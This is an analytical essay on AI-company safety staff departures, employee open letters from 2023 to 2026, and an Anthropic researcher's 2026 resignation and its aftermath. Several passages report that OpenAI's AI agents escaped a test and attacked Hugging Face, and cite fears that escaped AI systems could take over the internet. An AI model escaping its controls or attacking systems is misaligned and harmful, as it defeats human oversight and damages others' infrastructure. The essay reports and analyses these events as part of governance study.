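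Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left the same month. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) links his departure to a reorganisation but gives no reason in his own words. He may have objected to the reorganisation, lost an internal contest or wanted a change. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer. We can only guess whether any of these people left in protest.

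### Did OpenAI dismantle its safety teams?

OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024. Early in 2026 it also disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team and transferred the members to other teams, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission" (quoted by Data Phoenix), so The Next Web's description of it as the successor to Superalignment seems misleading. Closing it probably removed little capacity to find or fix dangerous faults in models.

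The July 2026 reorganization affected many more safety staff. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain temporarily took over Heidecke's job. Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". OpenAI had given a similar explanation for absorbing the Superalignment team two years earlier.

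This argument is reasonable, because engineers can easily ignore a separate safety team, as the history of Superalignment suggests, and a team that sees a model only at the end can do little except approve or delay it. Critics answer that safety staff who report to the head of research have less power to delay a release their boss wants. Whether the arrangement helps or harms safety therefore depends a good deal on whether the person at the top will accept a delay, which an organisation chart does not show.

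In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The report attracted particular attention because OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier article and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

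The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Next Web kept that article up and added OpenAI's denial. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic only in February, stayed to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody appears to have lost a job. A list of teams that OpenAI has dissolved can fairly include Preparedness only if it notes that the company denies this and that the practical difference may be small.

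Early that month OpenAI had also slowed the development of its next model, because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company classed as critical. Slowing down a leading model is expensive, so this is better evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously than a team's name. It is unclear who made the decision or whether anyone inside the company had to argue for it. The company may have listened to its critics, or its executives may have followed a written rule.

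### How unusual were the departures?

Judging whether safety staff left OpenAI at an unusual rate would require four figures that are not established for 2024 to 2026: how many safety staff it employed, how many new safety researchers it hired, how quickly people left its other teams, and how quickly safety staff left other AI companies. Kokotajlo's estimate is the closest to a rate, but it covers only one group in one year.

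The significance of fourteen departures out of thirty depends on how many comparable employees would have left over the same months anyway. If the ordinary rate was 10 per cent, one would expect three departures, and chance would almost never produce fourteen. If it was 30 per cent, one would expect nine, and chance would produce fourteen or more about one time in twenty-five. These estimates hold only if people decide independently. Employees often follow a respected leader or leave because their team has closed, which makes clusters of departures less surprising than these estimates would imply.

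Many people who did not work on safety also left OpenAI. Twelve executives left in about the first eight months of 2026, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. In April alone, OpenAI lost the head of its video app, its vice-president for science and the technology chief of its business products, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, at least seven researchers went to Meta. Rival companies were offering AI specialists a great deal of money, and safety researchers had attractive places to go. Turnover was high across the company, but these figures are not enough to tell whether it was higher or lower than among safety staff.

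Whether the group shrank also depends on how many people OpenAI hired. If it replaced the fourteen people on Kokotajlo's list with four, the group shrank by a third, but if it hired twenty, the group grew. Press coverage is also uneven, because newspapers report it when a safety researcher resigns, but seldom when one joins or when someone in the billing department resigns.

The reasons staff gave for leaving are better evidence than the number who left. Several people corroborated Leike's complaint about compute. Kokotajlo and Brundage both found it difficult to publish at OpenAI, and their complaint is more credible because they disagreed about how far to trust the company. These accounts make it likely that, in 2024, people who worked on long-term risks had trouble getting both resources and permission to publish.

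The reasons staff gave for resigning between 2024 and 2026 don't show growing alarm about a single problem. In 2026, Hitzig objected to advertising and Kalinowski to a military contract, rather than to the neglect of research on superintelligence. The reports mention no public complaint from the senior safety staff who left that summer.

### What happens to those who stay

The quieter exits of 2026 could mean that OpenAI had dealt with the complaints of 2024, or that most of the people who would have complained had already left. If the members who care most leave first, as Hirschman feared, an organisation changes even if those who stay keep the same views.

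Suppose that fifteen researchers in a group of thirty think their leaders are reckless. Over a year, twelve of the worried researchers and two of the others resign. Three of the remaining sixteen are worried, so their share has fallen from half to less than a fifth. If the company then hires ten people who have read about the resignations and want to join anyway, the worried may be three out of twenty-six. A staff survey would accurately show a large rise in confidence in the leadership, but it would not show that the leadership had improved.

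The three who are left may also find it harder to speak. Kokotajlo told Goldman that which views count as reasonable inside a company depends on majority opinion and people's incentives, so it was unsurprising that AI companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* quotes Brundage, who was far more sympathetic to the company, warning colleagues as he left that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink". Sutskever's departure had already shown how much one person's absence can matter, since nobody else on his team could get it the chips it wanted.

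In June 2024 Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still much in demand. That contentment is hard to interpret. Many employees may have compared the critics' arguments with what they saw at work and concluded that the critics were wrong, and they were better placed to judge than outsiders. But they had also chosen to stay, and most of them had a financial stake in the company.

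It would help to ask people who were worried in 2024 but stayed whether they had changed their minds, and why. Their answers would be good evidence that OpenAI had learned from its critics if they pointed to more compute, fewer obstacles to publication, or a launch that somebody had managed to stop, but not if they had merely stopped raising the subject.

Selective exit also distorts comparisons between companies. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic and took their concerns with them. A company that recruits its rivals' critics may well have more internal criticism than those rivals, partly because of whom it hired.

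## Open letters from AI employees, 2023 to 2026

Employees who would not criticise their company alone may still sign a letter with others. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling for Sam Altman's return as chief executive. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies for a right to warn people about risks. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of rival companies asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI down. Of these three groups, only the 2024 signatories asked for something that would have made it easier to criticise an AI company.

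### The letter that brought Altman back

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI so that the whole organisation, in the company's words, "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability" (quoted in Reason, 2023). On 17 November four of the directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, explaining only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said that two executives had told directors in October about bad experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. So people at OpenAI could take complaints about their chief executive to the board.

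OpenAI's staff wrote to the board on Monday. According to the text reproduced in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, they complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, and that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They said they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Brockman unless the board reinstated both men, appointed two new independent directors and then resigned. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

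Hirschman thought that managers listen more to members who might really leave, and about 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees said they might. Within days Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors had left the board. He rejoined the board the following March.

The staff had a fair complaint. A law firm later reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, which published a summary. The review found that the old directors had acted within their powers, but hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer them. It also found that worries about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. The signers did not think they were voting against safety, and many probably thought they were saving the company from incompetent directors. The researcher Noam Brown warned that without the return of Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", as The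 Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

Their letter nevertheless weakened the board, the only body that could overrule Altman. After November 2023, everybody at OpenAI knew that the directors could dismiss the chief executive only if the staff accepted it. An employee could still take a safety concern to the board, but the board could hardly act on it against an executive her colleagues supported. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* objects that every board has to avoid angering the people it depends on. That is true of ordinary companies, but OpenAI had given control to a non-profit so that people with a financial stake would not have the last word, and most of the signers had such a stake.

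### Why did they sign?

That month OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors, who had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. Leaving looked unusually safe because Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and the head of the software company Salesforce had offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned (Fortune, 2023).

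Few of the OpenAI employees who threatened to move to Microsoft wanted to go there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) says that staff thought the company was bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. One former employee called the plan a bluff, according to Wccftech, and others said they had felt pressure to sign. The staff's threat worked without anyone having to carry it out, as did OpenAI's threats to departing employees' equity.

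The letter also gave people who agreed with the board a reason to sign. Once 700 of their colleagues had said they would leave, keeping Altman out would have left almost no OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever also signed the letter on Monday, although he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had voted for the dismissal. He testified in May 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. The later signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what people thought of Altman than the early ones are.

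In a 2024 interview, Toner added fear to the list of motives, saying that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid of what would happen to them if he returned. She gave no examples. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* discounts general claims of this kind, because a journalist could find five frightened employees at almost any large company, but still treats the staff's support as only modest evidence that the board was wrong. Voss (2023), an OpenAI employee who wrote during the crisis, reported feeling "safe expressing myself to leadership". Voss seems sincere, but supported Altman and Brockman, and the doubt is whether employees who did not support them felt safe too.

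Only 23 people had not signed by Monday night, which made them easy to notice. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused "despite pressure to do so". He agreed that the directors had lost too much trust to stay, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. (It called for two independent directors and left the other seats open.)

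OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, telling staff that he had leaked information. He says the leak was a safety document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also says that before he was fired, a company lawyer asked him whether his team was loyal and what he had been doing during the board crisis. He had earlier received an official warning for sending directors a memo that criticised OpenAI's security, and he says the company told him that without that warning, he would have been warned this time rather than fired. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. If he is right, the company punished him for taking a concern to its board, which is a more serious charge than punishing him for not signing a letter.

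The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, argues that if the company froze out those who refused to sign, the 95 per cent support often attributed to the staff is meaningless, because many will have signed to protect themselves. That goes too far. Fear may have led people to join a large majority, but that majority had to exist first, and it formed over a single weekend. An early count in *~700 out of ~770 OpenAI employees have signed the letter*, made when about 90 per cent of the staff had signed, gives a small sign that support was uneven. Of the nine people who wrote one paper on the inner workings of AI models and still worked at OpenAI, only five had signed. Nine people are too few to prove much, and some of the other four may have signed later.

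### A right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared seven months later. Its signers wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. They did not name OpenAI's board, but it was the best-known example and had recently failed to remove the company's chief executive.

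Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, the company under most suspicion. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, although OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism by former employees twelve days earlier. The only current employee who gave a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at present and had signed partly to show that the demands applied to every leading AI company.

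They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with financial benefits that the critic has already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which they may also raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
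4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle went further than the promise OpenAI had just made not to cancel anyone's vested units. CNBC, quoted by thezvi, found that in at least two sales OpenAI had let former employees sell no more than $2 million of their units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. A company that sets such limits can make it harder for a critic to sell her units without cancelling any of them. One former employee wrote in late May to ask whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from sales, and had not received an answer by the time of CNBC's report.

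The important word in the second principle is "verifiably", which the signers put before "anonymous". An employee should be able to check for herself that her managers cannot identify her. The choice of recipients also matters. A board may side with the chief executive, and a regulator may not understand the technology, so she needs another place to take her concerns.

The third principle covers roughly what non-disparagement agreements restrict, and the fourth covers what confidentiality agreements restrict. An engineer could criticise her company's testing in a newspaper under the third principle. The fourth would also let her give the newspaper the test results, but only after she had tried everything else, much as De George required.

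Ordinary whistleblower laws would not be enough, because they focus on illegal conduct. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, gave the example of OpenAI's published rules for testing its models for catastrophic risks, which were thorough but voluntary. If managers gave the testing team too little time to follow them, the company would be breaking a promise but probably not a law, and an employee who noticed could complain only to the company itself. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented Daniel Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made the same point on CNN. A law making such promises binding would therefore also give employees something they could report.

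### The replies, and the objection about leaks

A spokeswoman for OpenAI told The New York Times that the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google declined to comment. OpenAI's reply did not mention any of the four principles, and the company used almost the same words that August when a journalist asked why its safety researchers were leaving. OpenAI and other AI companies later adopted policies for reporting concerns, so its first public answer may have been worse than its eventual response.

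Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, answered the signers much more fully. He thought that whistleblowers needed some protection, but that the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". Confidential information from an AI company can be dangerous in itself. Achiam also thought the letter would damage an arrangement that had served safety researchers well, in which they could voice worries about AI in public as much as they liked, provided they did not reveal secrets. Once colleagues suspected that a safety researcher might publish what she heard, they would stop inviting her to meetings about new products.

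Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues there did ask for her views before a launch, even though they knew she might delay it, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply answers only part of the objection, because a colleague who delays a launch by arguing against it in a meeting is easier to trust than one who may give a journalist the minutes.

The signers' request covered only information about risks, and they accepted that nobody should release more of it than necessary, so "carte blanche" is an exaggeration. But they also wanted staff to stay free to go to the public until companies had an adequate anonymous process. By their own account no such process existed, so this exception would have applied immediately. They also did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee who had lost an argument on its merits could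 sincerely believe that the process had failed.

The exception was meant to give companies a reason to build a good reporting process, since they have little reason to do so if they face no consequences for lacking one. thezvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good, and would rely instead on people who are prepared to break the rules and accept the punishment when the danger is great enough. Few people are prepared to do that, and those few may not know about the danger. It would be better to make the second principle work, because an employee who can give the test results to a competent outside body in confidence seldom needs to publish them.

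Platformer complained that the signers accused their employers of recklessness with few details. Confidentiality agreements explain much of this, but not all. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", that Altman had seemed to agree, and that little had changed. Readers needed more accounts like this to judge how reckless the companies were, but not to judge the letter's main concern, whether employees had anywhere to report recklessness.

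Signing in itself seems to have done the signers little harm. Most of the named signers had already left their companies, and Kokotajlo had put his equity at risk before the letter existed. Nanda was still at Google DeepMind two years later, which is mildly reassuring about Google, though the letter was aimed mainly at another company.

### Pacing the Frontier

Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the Pentagon's demands for looser limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway, and the next large letter contained no requests to the employers.

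*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI may improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society may then need to slow development to gain time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody can make all of them slow down together. The signers therefore did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

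The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). It came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman had already made a similar point on a podcast after the break-in, saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

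Many executives signed it themselves. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed:

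| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's larger share might mean its staff were more worried, which would not be surprising given that the company had recruited several of OpenAI's critics. It might also mean people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed.

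thezvi admired the wording because it let people with very different opinions sign. Somebody who thought a slowdown premature could still want the option. "Pacing" sounded milder than "pausing", and the text did not spell out the worst that could happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, thought it too mild. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement by praising the commutes it might make possible. Soares was still glad that the statement existed. thezvi answered that a call to stop would have lost many signatures.

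Some signers added blunter personal comments. Leo Gao and Micah Carroll both gave their names and listed OpenAI as their employer. Gao wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Carroll, who worked on the dangers of misaligned models, thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be needed.

### From anonymous leavers to named employees

What Gao and Carroll wrote does not show that critics had become safer since 2024, when no serving OpenAI employee would sign a letter by name. The two criticised a race between companies, not OpenAI itself, and revealed no secrets. If Achiam was right about the old arrangement, they could probably have written much the same in 2024. Achiam himself signed *Pacing the Frontier*, two years after calling the demand for a right to disclose "obviously crazy". Serving employees would have to sign the 2024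 demands by name to show that critics had become safer.

OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly punish people openly for signing a statement the companies had endorsed. A slower penalty, such as a missed promotion, would be very hard to trace to one signature among more than a thousand, and it is not established whether any signer suffered one.

Having many signatories gives each of them some protection, since a company can dismiss one researcher much more easily than 350. It can also make their colleagues feel pressure to sign, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. In 2026, only about 4 per cent of the staff at these companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first evening, so employees who did not sign were in the majority and had little to fear. A signature on it is therefore better evidence of the signer's beliefs than a signature on the letter for Altman, although signing it took less courage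 than signing *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Greater alarm must be part of the explanation. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, wrote that the recent pace had still been "a shock". But at one point only 76 of the 1,171 signers had left a comment, and they were probably among the more worried. The mild wording that attracted the other signers also makes it hard to tell how alarmed they were.

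Employers' readiness to endorse the statement probably explains more. The statement did not commit them to any delay or cost them any revenue. Even if governments eventually slowed everyone down, no company would fall behind its rivals. The endorsements may still be sincere, since a company that would gladly slow down if the others did, but fears being the only one, has good reason to ask a government to coordinate them. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would endorse the same statement, so outsiders cannot tell from an endorsement which kind of company made it.

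John Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and was by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. Designing them would take staff and time, and might require a company to show its rivals how fast it was moving.

Readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether the statement would have any effect. One thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as in 2023, and compared this one to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons, which governments largely ignored. Another, who sometimes advises policymakers, replied that officials often don't know which problems are important, and that a credible public warning makes it easier for them to justify acting.

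## Anthropic: Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed in public

Six weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers said publicly that he was right about the danger, and within days the chief executive largely agreed. Anthropic kept building more powerful models. The episode is fairly good evidence that its staff could speak safely in September 2026, but much weaker evidence that they could change what the company did.

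### Severance agreements and an earlier departure

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and have presented it ever since as the more careful of the two. So it was awkward when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there at the end of June 2024 that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked people to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied there within days. He said the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He accepted that using these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that people who had signed were free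 to say so, but admitted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

These terms were much milder than OpenAI's, since they put only severance at risk. The correction was less impressive, because Anthropic began it nine days after OpenAI's memo to former employees and explained it publicly only after Habryka had raised the matter. McCandlish's promise not to enforce the old terms also covered only safety, so a former employee who wanted to say that Anthropic had treated her team badly still depended on the company's goodwill. That October, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models, to promise that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

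Few former employees used this freedom to attack the company. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on its safeguards team, came closest when he resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. But he didn't name a decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong, so the company had little to respond to.

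### What Coxon said

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to Monday, but *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) dates it to Tuesday, and Forlini (2026) dates it to 8 September.

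Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon also did not think private companies should be making such decisions alone. He was leaving the industry, and he urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

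Forlini complained that Coxon never said what anyone should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, since Coxon's sixth post said the remedy might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). But he did not say who should impose such a ban or how it would end.

Coxon disclosed very little, although journalists called him a whistleblower. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His posts came closest to a disclosure when he wrote that executives expressed fear in private and softened their language for the press. This was only partly a secret, because he also told Mills that serious industry leaders had said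 on the record that AI might cause human extinction.

The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Jan Leike's similar complaint about OpenAI had reached about 6 million people in 2024, and Sharma's letter about 1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres over the previous few months. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. Because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right.

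Coxon's resignation got politicians' attention. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing Cruz and two other senators together behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests. But the article appeared four days after he resigned, and senators seldom negotiate a bill that quickly. It is not established that he testified to Congress. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he was due to testify on 5 October to the New York City Council, whose speaker had asked AI whistleblowers to come forward.

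### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied within hours, "Jacob is correct here." He thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

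Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

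Their statements mainly confirmed that people who build AI are afraid of it, and gave much less support to Coxon's accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger came close to denying the accusation when he said Anthropic was trying its best. Marks came closer to accepting it, since developers are not obviously acting responsibly if they continue under commercial pressure to build something they think could kill everyone. Benton, in two words, may have been agreeing with the accusation or only with the fear.

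This matters because Anthropic's leaders have always said that AI is dangerous, so an employee who repeats it is agreeing with them, however alarming it sounds to everyone else. Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan was more like dissent, although he was also describing the state of work that he led. Few airlines would keep a head of safety who made a comparable admission in public.

No penalty against Hubinger, Marks or Benton is publicly known, though a subtle one might not become apparent for a year or more. Anthropic doesn't appear to have asked any of them to delete or retract anything, and its chief executive soon took much the same position in public.

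### What Anthropic did next

In its first official response, the company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But on 12 September, Dario Amodei published a long essay calling for a slowdown, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a large group of AI systems might behave if it escaped control. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: AI companies would admit independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and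 limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic would take only the first step on its own. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", and that it was a way of keeping control over the technology. paddo has a point, because an employee who hears the chief executive share her fears has less reason to resign or organise, even if nothing else happens. But people can agree about a danger and honestly disagree about what to do, and a company that adopted every critic's remedy would be showing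 poor judgment.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, but that evaluators could examine the evidence on the public's behalf. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

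In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already doubted that such an arrangement could work. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments require it. Karpf thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron. He had seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expected that an evaluator working beside its staff for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for one. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR was neither independent nor large enough, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, but they could still hope for a job there.

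METR's conduct since then is a partial answer to Karpf. In August Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report was less confident and called it plausible that the true speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and said publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November METR also published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025.

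So METR was willing to contradict the company in public, a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and a company that wants the industry to slow down has a good reason not to publish it. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust a judgement by METR that they can't check.

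The arrangement shows less about how Anthropic treats dissent among its own staff. METR's employees have no Anthropic shares to lose, and no Anthropic manager decides their promotions. A company could accept criticism from six visitors and still make life difficult for an engineer who said the same thing.

### Was Coxon a reliable witness?

Some sceptics thought Coxon's resignation was a publicity campaign. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive article quoting him, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo replied that this was an ordinary press embargo, which anybody leaving with a message might arrange. The embargo shows that Coxon wanted a large audience, which he probably would not deny. Sceptics also made claims about money from safety advocacy fellowships. paddo found these claims weaker but noted that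 nobody had answered them.

A better objection is that Coxon barely knew Anthropic. He told Mills that he had worked there for four months. According to another account, he arrived in July, which would make it ten weeks at most, and some critics said six weeks. He also worked on making models more capable, not on safety. This makes him a weak witness to how Anthropic makes decisions. His colleagues' agreement partly makes up for this, but only on the points they confirmed.

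His financial interests do not suggest dishonesty. Equity at Anthropic begins to vest after six months, and he left about two months before that. Coxon therefore gave up shares he had not yet earned, although the headline on Mills's article, with the phrase "gave up his equity", makes this sound like Daniel Kokotajlo's sacrifice. Even so, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so he would probably have made a lot of money by staying two more months.

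Coxon's message was a poor way to profit from the equity he still owned in OpenAI, although a cynic could say that he gained by damaging its main rival. He accused OpenAI's staff of understanding the danger less well than Anthropic's did, and a ban on improving models would have hurt both companies.

### Could the warnings have helped to sell shares?

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting people to think it was. The suspicion is that warning that a technology could end humanity attracts investors by making it sound extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering in June. Karpf believed that Amodei's fears were genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

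Marketing is a poor explanation of what Hubinger and Marks wrote. A claim that AI will soon be immensely powerful might attract investors, but they seem more likely to worry when Anthropic's own alignment lead says the company has no plan for controlling such AI. Alarm also encourages politicians to restrict the product. And a company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic would have had to discuss them anyway.

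The offering went ahead on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day. The warnings did not ruin the sale, but nobody can tell whether they raised or lowered the price, because that depends on what investors would have paid if Coxon had resigned quietly.

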